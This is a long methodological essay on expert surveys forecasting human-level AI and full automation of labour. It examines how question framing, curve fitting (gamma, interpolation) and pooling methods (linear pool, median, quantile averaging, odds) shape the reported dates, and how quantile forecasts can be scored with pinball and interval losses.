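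Nobody has established why the two formats differ. One possible reason is that the form for dates has no box for "never", so most people who doubt that the milestone will ever arrive leave out that doubt and enter a number such as 50 years. A few evidently entered an enormous number instead, since the mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI is about 457,000 years.

Unstated doubt that HLMI will ever arrive probably explains part of the gap between the two groups, but not all of it. For a rough check using the raw medians, suppose the people who gave dates had silently set aside a 35% chance that HLMI never arrives. Multiplying their curve by 0.65 turns 23%, 50% and 77% into about 15%, 33% and 50%, surprisingly close to the other group's 10%, 30% and 50%. But 35% is a lot of doubt when respondents are assuming that science continues undisturbed. When Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box,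 only about one respondent in six ticked it at the 90% level.

The numbers listed in the question may also affect the answers. Respondents who are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% are led to draw a curve that runs nearly to certainty, and they decide only how many years it spans. Respondents who are given 10, 20 and 40 years make three separate judgements of likelihood, and a cautious person can give a fairly low probability each time. If this explanation is right, listing different years should change the curve through the answers. The organisers could test this by giving half of the fixed-years group 5, 15 and 30 years instead and checking whether the two halves' answers fit the same curve. They could as easily test whether asking for dates suppresses doubt that the milestone will ever arrive, by adding a "never" box for half of the people who give dates.

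### What the random draw can settle

The two HLMI groups had roughly 850 people each, assigned at random. In the survey, 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Suppose these people give unusual dates. Random assignment would put about 88 of them in each group, give or take nine, and a difference that small cannot move a median from 20 years to 40. The same reasoning applies to seniority, nationality, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure, so the question format caused the gap between the medians.

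The low response rate may make the dates too early for the profession as a whole, because researchers who expect AI soon may be more willing to fill in a survey about AI. But this would affect both groups equally, so the difference between their answers is still an effect of the question format, at least among researchers who answer surveys.

Randomly assigning respondents to two question formats measures how far apart the formats push their answers, but it can't show which group is right. A drug trial can include patients who take nothing, and their health is the standard for judging everyone else. A survey has no such group, because nobody states a belief without answering some question. The experiment therefore can't show what the answers would be without a push, and both formats might push them in the same direction.

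A "right" answer could also mean either a faithful one, which reports what the respondent believes, or an accurate one, which fits what later happens. A format might do well on one and badly on the other. Even the arrival of HLMI would settle little about accuracy. If it came in 2040, the people who gave dates would have put about even odds on its coming by then, and the typical person who gave probabilities about one in four, so neither group would have been clearly wrong. Only a run of milestones with known dates could show which format is more accurate, and this report covers that record later.

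The organisers say they do not know whether one framing is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the survey shows that the framings err in opposite directions, so their errors may not cancel in the combined estimate of 2047.

### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI's second large effect comes from describing the milestone as the automation of either every *task* (HLMI) or every *occupation* (FAOL). Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and concern what is feasible, not what people adopt. The combined forecasts of the year by which each has a 50% chance of happening have been far apart in all three rounds.

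| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The 10% dates in 2023 were much closer, at 2027 and 2037.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL again appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not create it. Among people who gave dates, the median wait for an even chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The exact year 2116 does depend partly on the fitting. The longest horizon on the fixed-years form for FAOL was 50 years, and the median answer at that horizon was only 10%, so the date at which that half of the sample reaches an even chance lies well beyond any the survey asked them about.

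Any gap would be awkward, but this one also runs in the wrong direction. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job and every task in a plumber's, and on the face of it no occupation is left over. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and the probability that it has arrived by any given date should be at least as high. Yet respondents put FAOL later at both the 10% and 50% points. FAOL's wording is, if anything, looser, because it requires only that machines "could be built" to do each job.

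Randomisation is less informative here than it was for dates and probabilities. It shows that the FAOL questions, as a set, produce later dates than the HLMI question. But the two differ in more than the word "occupation", and randomisation doesn't identify which difference causes the gap. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists several possible causes, some of which can be checked against other answers in the same survey.

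Respondents who date high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are asked to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Those who date full automation of labour (FAOL) are not, so they may be allowing for wars, pandemics or a collapse of research. The average probability of the milestone arriving within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Even if a disruption ruled out automation for the whole period, respondents would have to put the chance of disruption at about 65% (1 − 12.3/34.7) for the condition to explain the entire gap. The ten-year figures, 18.3% and 6.0%, give 67%. It is hard to believe that AI researchers on average thought science more likely than not to break down by 2033, but the condition may explain a small part of the gap.

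Before respondents date the full automation of labor (FAOL), they date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated, and date that too. When they reach the question about all occupations, they have already given a late date for a difficult job, and FAOL cannot sensibly come before it. Respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) don't answer these questions first.

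This explanation is plausible. A forecaster might give each of three hard jobs a 50% chance of being automatable by 2050. If she treats the jobs as independent, the chance that all three are automatable by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and every such job she adds lowers it further. If she expects one general breakthrough to deliver all three together, the chance stays at 50%. Questions about surgeons and salespeople encourage her to consider jobs separately, while the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" encourages her to think of a single breakthrough. Both views are reasonable, and the same person could take either, depending on what she had just read. However, every respondent who dated FAOL answered the questions about jobs first, so nobody can compare them with respondents who didn't.

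**Physical work.** During question testing the organisers came to suspect that some people picture manual labour when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. A researcher who pictures software for the one question and a robot plumber for the other would naturally give different dates. Other answers in the survey count against this as the main cause. Respondents gave an even chance within 17 years that AI could physically install the wiring in a new house, which is sooner than HLMI at 24 years and much sooner than FAOL at 93. They thought that publishable mathematical proofs would take longer than the wiring, at 22 years. And when they named the last occupations to go, the largest group of answers fell under computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. These are mostly not jobs that depend on hands.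 (Having just answered a question about AI researchers may have put computing in people's minds.)

Some respondents asked when full automation of labor (FAOL) will be feasible may instead estimate when it will be adopted. The phrase suggests an economy in which the jobs have gone, which could come decades after machines were able to do the work. The question tells respondents to think about feasibility, but those in a hurry may miss or forget this. Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what the question asked. Some of the 774 people who answered it very likely misread it the same way, but how many did, and how much later this made their dates, is unknown.

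There may be another, similar cause. Both questions tell respondents to disregard whatever depends on being human, but occupations bring this to mind far more readily than tasks do. Respondents who are asked about nurses, managers or actors have to disregard the part of the job that exists because people want to deal with a human, and they may not do so fully.

The organisers could easily separate these causes by varying whether the FAOL question includes the assumption about undisturbed science, whether it comes before or after the four jobs, and whether it repeats that adoption does not count. Combining these choices makes eight versions, so with 774 respondents each version would go to about 97 people. That is few for answers this scattered, but the effect they are looking for is measured in decades.

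### One event or two

The gap is a framing effect only insofar as HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event, and the organisers are undecided whether they do. They write that participants may think of tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest.

Readers who take HLMI and FAOL as one event see a contradiction in the answers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, put the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Adamczewski, who also takes them as one event, pools the two sets of answers into one estimate for the automation of "all tasks or occupations". Together with his other changes to the method, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One of his reasons for pooling is that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the FAOL date, though the survey paper gives the two equal prominence. Anyone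 who quotes only 2047, the HLMI date, is choosing the earlier of two answers to what may be one question. Adamczewski says he is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

The argument for treating the two milestones as separate events is that a job is more than a list of tasks. A manager also decides which task comes next, notices when a task no longer makes sense, remembers earlier promises, and is responsible for the result. Machines could conceivably beat people at every task, when given each one separately with clear instructions, and still be unable to do the job. On this view, respondents can consistently expect FAOL later than machines that beat people at every task, and a pooled date of 2073 doesn't estimate the date of either milestone.

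This explanation has some merit, but it conflicts with the wording of HLMI and doesn't easily account for the size of the gap. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task unaided, including deciding what to do next and keeping track of promises. A forecaster who leaves such work out has weakened the definition, which is a misreading like taking FAOL to mean adoption. Even then, she would need a reason to think that machines able to do everything else would take another half-century or more to learn this work. It seems likelier that the two phrases bring different pictures to mind than that researchers hold a considered theory about the distance between tasks and jobs. The answers can't rule out such a theory, however, because the survey gave the two wordings to different random groups, so we can't tell whether one person shown both definitions side by side would still give different dates.

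Adamczewski also found that, for the years 2080 and 2100, respondents' fitted curves for FAOL fall into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, while those for HLMI do not. This would happen if some people were estimating when automation would become feasible and others when it would be complete throughout the economy. The two answer formats might also produce the clusters by themselves, since the people who gave probabilities for FAOL gave very low ones. Separating the responses by format would show how much of the split is due to the milestone itself.

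### Whether respondents have a distribution to report

This section has so far assumed that each researcher already has a probability distribution in mind, and that the wording distorts it when she reports it. She may instead work out an answer on the spot, from the wording of the question and whatever it brings to mind. In that case, there is no underlying belief for a better question to recover, so no format can be more faithful to it than another.

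Several results suggest that the answers are rough estimates. The medians are round numbers of the kind people use when guessing, such as 5, 20 and 50 years, or 10%, 30% and 50%. Researchers also seem not to have discussed their forecasts with each other. When the 2023 survey asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "Not much" and only 10% "A lot". Yet in the raw answers, one respondent in seven put an even chance of HLMI within 7 years, and another one in seven put it at 50 years or more. AI Impacts says that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across framings, and that individual predictions must be fairly inaccurate on average because they vary so widely.

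The survey's questions about human extinction show a smaller inconsistency of the same kind as the one between tasks and occupations. In 2023 the organisers put three versions of one question to different random groups. The first asked for the chance that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and its median was 5%. The second asked for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. This is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely, but its median was 10%. The third added a limit of 100 years to the first, and its median was also 5%. Medians at these levels jump between round numbers, so the difference between 5% and 10% might reflect a small change in opinion. But the share of people who gave more than 10% was also highest for loss of control, at 51%, compared with 47% for the general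 question and 41% for the one with a time limit. As with HLMI and FAOL, the description that is easier to picture drew the higher probability.

Some changes in wording have little effect. The median stayed between 5% and 10% across three wordings, and adding an example to a question about safety research made no difference. Other changes can move answers much more. Karger and colleagues found that a group of respondents gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and being asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, this has been seen only once, and that nobody has shown the lower figures to be more reliable. Both points are fair, but if the result holds up, the low probabilities that people type into a percentage box are a poor guide to the size of the chance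 they have in mind, and the fixed-years framing relies on those probabilities.

However, answers to the two forms of the question were 17 years apart in both 2022 and 2023, and both moved 11 years earlier after a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. People making numbers up with no reference to anything would not produce this pattern, so researchers are responding to something in the world, and in a similar way whichever form they get.

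A third way of asking gives some further support. The survey had respondents estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If an area has covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection from such answers was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years that the organisers got by asking about HLMI directly, closer still to the 17 from the group that gave dates, and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The comparison is loose, because one researcher's area is much narrower than the full range of human tasks. The method also ignores any acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. But the question is about work that respondents know at first hand, and it mentions neither a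 date nor a probability.

There are two accounts of this effect. In one, people hold a belief, perhaps a vague one, and each question format shifts it by a roughly constant amount. In the other, people share a general sense of how fast AI is progressing and construct a date or a probability from it when asked. Both accounts predict a steady gap between groups asked in different formats, but they differ on how a person will answer the same question a second time.

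Zhang and colleagues collected data that can help test whether researchers' forecasts are stable. According to a team member's comment on *2022 ai expert survey results*, people who answered in 2016 and again in 2019 saw exactly the same wording both times. Wording therefore can't explain any change in their answers, but a person who moved her median may simply have learned something from three years of research and news. Repeating the question after a few weeks would be a cleaner test. If someone said 20 years in March and 45 in April, with no notable news in between, she had no median to report. Answering 20 both times would suggest at least a settled way of answering, though the question format may still be influencing it.

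## From a few numbers per person to one curve for the group

ESPAI's organisers computed the 2047 date for HLMI from about 5,000 numbers, three from each of the 1,714 people who answered. They turned each person's three numbers into a complete curve and then averaged the curves. The organisers chose how to do both steps, and Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data with different choices to find out which ones change the result.

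*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains how the organisers cleaned the answers before fitting any curves. They deleted answers in which the probability fell as time passed, which 196 people had given at least once. They replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years, and found that the size of this number made no difference to their analysis. But it greatly affects a plain average of dates. Four such entries among roughly 850 people raise the mean wait by about 470,000 years, enough to explain the mean of 457,000 years for the 90% date of HLMI.

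### Fitting a curve to three answers

The organisers describe each respondent's beliefs with a gamma distribution, one of a family of lopsided curves often used for waiting times. Two numbers, the scale and the shape, define the curve. The scale stretches the time axis, so doubling it doubles every quantile. The shape determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if the shape is 1, starts at zero and rises if the shape is larger, and starts high and falls if it is smaller.

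The scale multiplies every date by the same amount, so the ratio between two dates depends only on the shape.

| Shape | 50% date ÷ 10% date | 90% date ÷ 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Only one gamma curve passes through a respondent's 10% and 50% dates, so those two answers also determine the curve's 90% date. Sometimes that date is close to her own answer. The median 10%, 50% and 90% answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma curve with shape 1.5 gives 4.9, 20 and 53. But the forecaster with the invented curve answered 2, 9 and 74 years. The gamma curve through her first two answers reaches 90% after about 25 years, at the end of 2051, while her own 90% date was the end of 2100.

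The computer can only find an imperfect fit, and the organisers had it minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. The curve through her 10% and 50% answers gives 99.95% at 74 years, where she said 90%. The squared gap is about 0.01, which is almost the maximum for overshooting a 90% answer because no fitted probability can exceed 100%. A flatter curve that gives 98% at 74 years must also give about 15% at 2 years and 45% at 9 years, and its total squared error is slightly larger, at 0.011. The first curve is therefore the better fit by least squares, even though it effectively ignores her last answer.

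Adamczewski found that where the gamma curve fitted the survey data badly, it often went through two answers and missed the third, which was always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent had put the 90% date 150 years away, but the fitted curve gave a 99.98% chance by then. He estimates that least squares produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses, although the typical fit was acceptable.

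His first fix keeps the gamma curve but changes the penalty to the log loss, −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], where p is the stated probability and q the fitted one. When p = 90%, the loss is lowest at q = 90%, where it equals 0.33. It rises to 0.76 at q = 99.95% and grows without limit as q approaches 100%. For the forecaster with the invented curve, the best gamma curve by this measure gives roughly 16%, 40% and 92% at her three dates. The fit now reflects all three answers but matches none of them, and it moves her median from 9 years to about 14.

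The other repair drops the gamma family and interpolates, drawing a smooth curve exactly through all three points. Adamczewski did this with his own proprietary method and published the fitted results. He argues that a curve made from three answers should at least match those answers unless there is a strong reason to believe in a particular family, and he knows of none for the gamma. This seems right, but the interpolation method still determines how her probability is spread over the 65 years between her median and her 90% date.

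Checking the fit can't show whether the curve is right beyond the last answer. The median answers for FAOL, among people who gave probabilities, were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 2 matches them almost perfectly, and it reaches 50% after 158 years and 90% after 366. Someone with those answers might equally believe that the chance will level off at 30%, but every gamma curve climbs to 100%, so it can't represent a chance that FAOL never happens.

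The group curve barely moved when Adamczewski changed the fitting method. He fitted the gamma with both penalties, tried two other standard families, the Weibull and the generalised gamma, and then used his interpolating curves. He says that he doesn't fully understand why the changes made so little difference. Averaging may be part of the reason. If 15% of the individual curves are 10 points too high at some date, they raise the average by only 1.5 points, and misfits at the 10% end can push it the other way. His result suggests that the group curve doesn't depend much on the fitting method, at least over the range that the answers cover. The individual curves can still fit badly, and the result doesn't test the possibility that the milestone never arrives, because every alternative he tried also assumes that it arrives eventually.

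### Combining the curves

An organiser with one curve per person can combine the curves by averaging either probabilities or dates. To average probabilities, she takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for a given date. Doing this for every date gives the linear pool, which ESPAI uses. To average dates, she takes the mean of the dates at which people's curves reach a given probability. Doing this for every probability is called quantile averaging.

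The linear pool and quantile averaging can give very different results. Suppose one expert spreads her belief evenly over the years 2028 to 2032, with 20% on each, and a second spreads his evenly over 2058 to 2062. The linear pool puts 10% on each of those ten years and nothing on the years between, so its cumulative probability stays at 50% from the end of 2032 until the start of 2058. Quantile averaging averages the experts' medians, the middle of 2030 and the middle of 2060, to get the middle of 2045. Every other quantile also lands halfway, so the group's forecast is 20% on each year from 2043 to 2047, even though both experts gave those years zero probability.

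Whether this is absurd depends on why the experts disagree. They may be reading the same trend line with different assumptions about, say, the growth of computing power, with each as likely to err in one direction as the other. The truth could then well lie between their forecasts. But if one thinks current methods suffice and the other thinks the field needs an idea nobody has had yet, neither has any argument for 2045, and a curve with two humps represents their views accurately.

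The organiser can also take the median of the probabilities at each date instead of the mean. If a third expert spreads his belief evenly over 2033 to 2037, his probability is the middle one of the three at every date, so the median curve is his curve. The linear pool would still give a one-third chance to 2058–2062, while the median curve gives it none. In a large group, different people hold the middle position at different dates, so outlying forecasts lose less of their weight. The median curve is still narrower than the linear pool.

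The median has the advantage of giving the same group curve whether the organiser takes the median probability at each date or the median date for each probability. Take an odd number of experts, 2m + 1, whose curves rise without jumps or flat stretches between 0% and 100%. Choose a probability p, and let d be the median of the dates at which the experts reach p. At least m + 1 experts reach p on or before d, so at least m + 1 curves are at p or higher on that date. At least m + 1 experts reach p on or after d, so at least m + 1 curves are at p or lower on that date. The median probability on date d is therefore p.

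Adamczewski relied on this property but noted that he had not found a proof. Hora and colleagues had proved it under certain conditions in 2013, in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*. The property can fail when the number of experts is even, because the usual median of two numbers is their mean. With only the first two experts, the median across probabilities is the linear pool and the median across dates is the quantile average. With 1,714 curves, the two middle ones are nearly always so close together that nobody would notice the difference.

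Another method takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. If two experts give a milestone a 1% and a 10% chance of arriving by some date, their odds are 1/99 and 1/9. The product is 1/891, and its square root is about 1/30, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. The linear pool gives 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the linear pool falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%.

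Adamczewski finds it appealing that the second method responds when an expert's probability changes by a factor of ten. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead that someone who has no view of her own and can't tell which of the two experts to trust should average their probabilities, because if each expert is equally likely to be the one worth believing, the chance of arrival is half of 10% plus half of 1%. They disagree about whether an extreme number reflects knowledge. A structural engineer who says 0.1% may have calculated it, while a survey respondent who types 0% often hasn't.

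The geometric mean of odds is unworkable for the ESPAI data. At nearly every date, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that the computer rounds them to those values, and many people entered 0% or 100% themselves. A single 0% makes the geometric mean of odds 0%, a single 100% makes it 100%, and if both are present it is undefined, as it would be for the first two experts throughout 2033 to 2057. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme values with milder ones, but the choice of limit then determined the result. He also found that the linear pool behaves roughly like a geometric mean of odds that treats everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%, which is a strange way to treat forecasts from people who were asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

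Quantile averaging fails on the same data because a few extreme dates can distort a mean. Four people can move one by 470,000 years. Capping the dates doesn't fix this, since the means in Müller and Bostrom's survey were late even with a cap. The median was the only method of combining dates that Adamczewski could apply.

### Sharper or wider

Much theory compares the linear pool with quantile averaging where the data permit both. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) shows that the two combined forecasts always have the same mean, but that the quantile average always has the lower variance. The invented experts each have a variance of about 2 squared years, and their means are 30 years apart. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, here 2 + 225, which gives a standard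 deviation of about 15 years. Quantile averaging leaves out the variance of the means and gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 years, the same as each expert's own.

A narrower forecast is better only if it is also calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that the linear pool, which averages forecasters' probabilities, is not calibrated even when the individual forecasters are. Suppose a milestone has an even chance of arriving by 2030, and two forecasters each hold independent evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. Each forecasts 80% or 20% accordingly, and each is calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the average is also 80%. But two independent pieces of evidence with odds of 4 to 1 each combine to give 16 to 1, so about 94% of such milestones would arrive on time, and the average is too close to 50%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues,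 2025) cites this result when it warns that its averaged curves may not be the most accurate way to combine the LEAP experts' forecasts.

The example assumes that the two forecasters have separate evidence. If they had read the same report, 80% would be the right answer when they agree. Most AI researchers read much the same papers and news, so the linear pool probably loses less with them than the theorem suggests.

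One limitation of the linear pool, according to Taylor and Meng, is that the combined forecast tends to be more spread out than its members' forecasts. This is a fault when the members' ranges are about right. But people's ranges are usually too narrow, as the experiments on temperatures and election years showed, and the extra width then makes the group's forecast better calibrated. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested the linear pool and quantile averaging on professional forecasts of US growth and inflation, and favoured quantile averaging. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, compared methods on 49 studies of expert judgement and found that quantile averaging gave the most concentrated forecasts but was less statistically accurate. A test at the 5% level would reject its accuracy in 28 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by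 chance.

An organiser who wants to tell a government how uncertain the experts are has another reason to prefer the linear pool. In *Measuring Uncertainty of A Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, Lahiri, Peng and Sheng argue that a policymaker should regard a combined forecast as no more certain than the forecast of one expert drawn at random from the group. The linear pool fits this view because drawing an expert at random, and then a date from that expert's distribution, gives dates with exactly the pooled probabilities.

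This evidence comes from quarterly economic forecasts and technical risk assessments, where people see the outcomes and learn how wide their ranges should be. It doesn't show which method suits a forecast of HLMI. The main argument for using the linear pool in AI surveys is the suspicion that each respondent is overconfident.

### What the choice does to ESPAI

The group curve Adamczewski prefers differs from the published ones in two important ways. It merges the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, and it takes the median of the curves instead of their mean.

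Comparing his dates directly with the published ones for HLMI mixes the effect of merging with the effect of using the median. The two effects can be roughly separated, because a linear pool of two equally weighted sets of answers is the average of their two linear pools. In 2037, for instance, the published FAOL curve is at 10% and the HLMI curve, by interpolation, is at about 31%, so a merged linear pool would be at about 21%. The fourth column of the table is estimated this way. The FAOL column gives Adamczewski's figures for the original method, in which the 50% date is 2110, not the published 2116.

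| Chance of arrival | HLMI, linear pool | FAOL, linear pool | Merged, linear pool (estimate) | Merged, median curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | about 2037 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 2070s | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | after 2110 | 2103 |

In the middle row, nearly all of the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from treating HLMI and FAOL as one event. Adamczewski reports that when his method fits a separate curve to each, the 50% dates also stay very close to the originals.

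Taking the median changes the other two rows. It delays the 20% date by about eleven years on top of the delay from merging, and it makes the 80% date earlier, probably much earlier, since the merged linear pool would reach only 65% by 2110. The median curve reaches 80% as soon as half the responses give at least 80%, however low the rest are. The linear pool averages all the responses, so the low ones pull it down. A large cluster of responses still puts FAOL near 0% in 2100, and with that cluster in the average, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

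In the same way, the median curve can hide a minority who expect early arrival. If a quarter of the respondents were sure of arrival by 2030 and everybody else gave it no chance, the linear pool would give a probability of 25% and the median curve 0%. I think this difference matters to a government that must prepare for an early arrival, because the median leaves out the people it most needs to hear about. Adamczewski chose the median only because it gives the same curve whether taken across dates or across probabilities. He rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low", though he thinks the choice has a large effect on the numbers.

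Reports of the survey often don't make clear which method produced a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2047 as a "median estimate", but this is the date at which the mean of all the curves reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. For HLMI the two dates are close, so the wording matters little at 50%, but describing the 20% or 80% date the same way could be wrong by a decade or more.

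### How sure the average is, and how much people disagree

The shaded 95% band around the published ESPAI curves is a bootstrap band, which shows how much the mean curve might have changed if the survey had happened to sample other respondents of the same kind. To compute it, the organisers' software repeatedly draws a new set of respondents at random from the actual ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean curve each time. The band marks the region that contains the middle 95% of these mean curves. Readers could easily mistake it for the range that contains 95% of individual researchers' forecasts.

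The confidence band around the mean is much narrower than the spread of opinion. Among the people who gave probabilities, the mean chance of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%, and the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. A standard deviation of about 30 percentage points would roughly fit such answers. With 850 respondents, the standard error of the mean is then 30/√850, or about one point, so a 95% band would run from about 33% to 37%. Four times as many respondents would halve the width of the band but leave the range from 4% to 75% unchanged. The band is thinner in the 2023 survey than in 2022 because the sample was larger. The organisers say in their caption that it does not reflect a convergence of views.

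Adamczewski replaces the band with a shaded area for the middle half of the individual curves. He would have liked to show a wider range, but the middle 95% covers almost the entire plot. By 2048, when his merged curve is at 20%, the middle half of responses runs from 1% to 60%. By 2103, when it is at 80%, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. He is more confident about this change than about any other in his reanalysis. He notes that some of the width comes from differences in question wording, so part of the apparent disagreement would disappear if everyone had answered the same version.

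LEAP's data can be used to compare disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. On many questions, its experts give 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each expert's three values if the quantity has a limit on one side only, and a beta distribution if it has limits on both sides. They minimise squared gaps between quantiles, whereas the fit for the other survey minimises squared gaps between probabilities. They then form a linear pool and split its variance into the two terms from the example above. The average of the experts' variances measures individual uncertainty, and the variance of their means measures disagreement. Across all the quantile questions in the first three survey waves, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

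A summary that leaves out disagreement among experts can give a narrower range than one that includes it. For example, LEAP asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The medians of their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which are points on the median curve, were 9%, 18% and 28%. The linear pool of the same forecasts includes the disagreement and has its quartiles at 7.3% and 34.6%, a range about 44% wider. Disagreement accounted for 47% of the variance on this question, and for 59% on the question about the share of drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2027.

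The split depends on the shape of the fitted curves, because the experts gave no quantiles below 25% or above 75%. The curves fill in that outer half of the probability, where most of the variance comes from. Murphy and colleagues note that the results may be less reliable in the tails. The split is also based on fewer than twenty questions, since each of the three waves had only five or six and not all of them asked for quantiles. The split is good evidence that neither source is negligible, but the difference between 49% and 51% means little.

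These LEAP questions concern quantities on a fixed date, and the method doesn't carry over directly to arrival dates. A date distribution may have a tail of centuries, which would dominate the variance, and any probability on "never" leaves the variance undefined. One solution is to fix a date and split the uncertainty about whether the milestone has arrived by then. If the group's average probability is p, the total variance is p(1 − p), and the variance of the individual probabilities is the part due to disagreement. For HLMI within 20 years, the total is 0.347 × 0.653, or 0.227. With a standard deviation of 30 percentage points among respondents, disagreement contributes 0.09, about 40% of the total, which is close to LEAP's share for quite different questions.

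## Scoring a distribution once the date is known

Suppose two people forecast the same AI milestone at the start of 2025. A gives 2028, 2035 and 2060 as her 10%, 50% and 90% dates, and B gives 2026, 2029 and 2040 as his. The milestone arrives in 2027. If each year stands for 1 January of that year, A's median is eight years too late and B's is two years too late.

B did better than A on every common score, but how much better depends on the score. For some other arrival dates, the choice of score would also change who did better. All of these scores are proper, so A and B each get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Lower is better for all of them.

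### The loss for one date

The pinball loss scores a single quantile. If a forecaster states q as the date by which the milestone has probability τ, and the milestone arrives at date y, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) if it arrives on or after the stated date
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it arrives before the stated date

For a 10% date, the penalty is 0.9 for each year the milestone arrives before that date and 0.1 for each year it arrives after. For a 90% date the rates are reversed, and for a median both are 0.5.

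| Stated probability | A's date | A's loss | B's date | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 2026 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 50% | 2035 | 0.5 × 8 = 4.0 | 2029 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| 90% | 2060 | 0.1 × 33 = 3.3 | 2040 | 0.1 × 13 = 1.3 |
| Sum | | 8.2 | | 2.4 |

The unequal rates are what make the loss proper. Let F be the curve the forecaster believes. If she moves q slightly later, her loss grows at the rate 1 − τ when the milestone arrives before q, which has probability F(q), and shrinks at the rate τ when it arrives afterwards. The slope of her expected loss is therefore

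(1 − τ) F(q) − τ [1 − F(q)] = F(q) − τ.

The slope of the expected loss is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when it is above τ, so the expected loss is lowest at her true quantile, where F(q) = τ.

Suppose A had given 2050 instead of 2060 as her 90% date to look more precise. With arrival in 2027, her loss on that date would have been 0.1 × 23 = 2.3 instead of 3.3, but she couldn't have known that in 2025. If her cumulative probability rises in a straight line from 50% in 2035 to 90% in 2060, she gives 74% to arrival by 2050. The slope of her expected loss, F(q) − 0.9, then averages −0.08 per year between 2050 and 2060, so by her own beliefs, stating 2050 raises her expected loss by 0.8.

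Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the loss stays proper if the organiser converts both dates to any scale on which a later date never has a lower value. The organiser may therefore measure time in months or on a logarithmic scale, or count every date after 2100 as 2100.

### The score for a range

A 10% date and a 90% date together make an 80% range. The interval score for a range is its width plus a penalty of 2/α for each year the outcome falls outside it, where α is the probability left outside the range, half on each side. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 per year. A's range is 32 years wide and the milestone arrives one year before it starts, so her score is 32 + 10 = 42. B's range is 14 years wide and contains the outcome, so his score is 14.

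The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses of the two end dates, multiplied by 2/α. If the outcome falls inside the range, the two losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l). If it falls before the range, the losses are (1 − α/2)(l − y) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y). The score is therefore the width in the first case and the width plus 2/α times the miss in the second. A's score is 10 × (0.9 + 3.3) = 42, and B's is 10 × (0.1 + 1.3) = 14.

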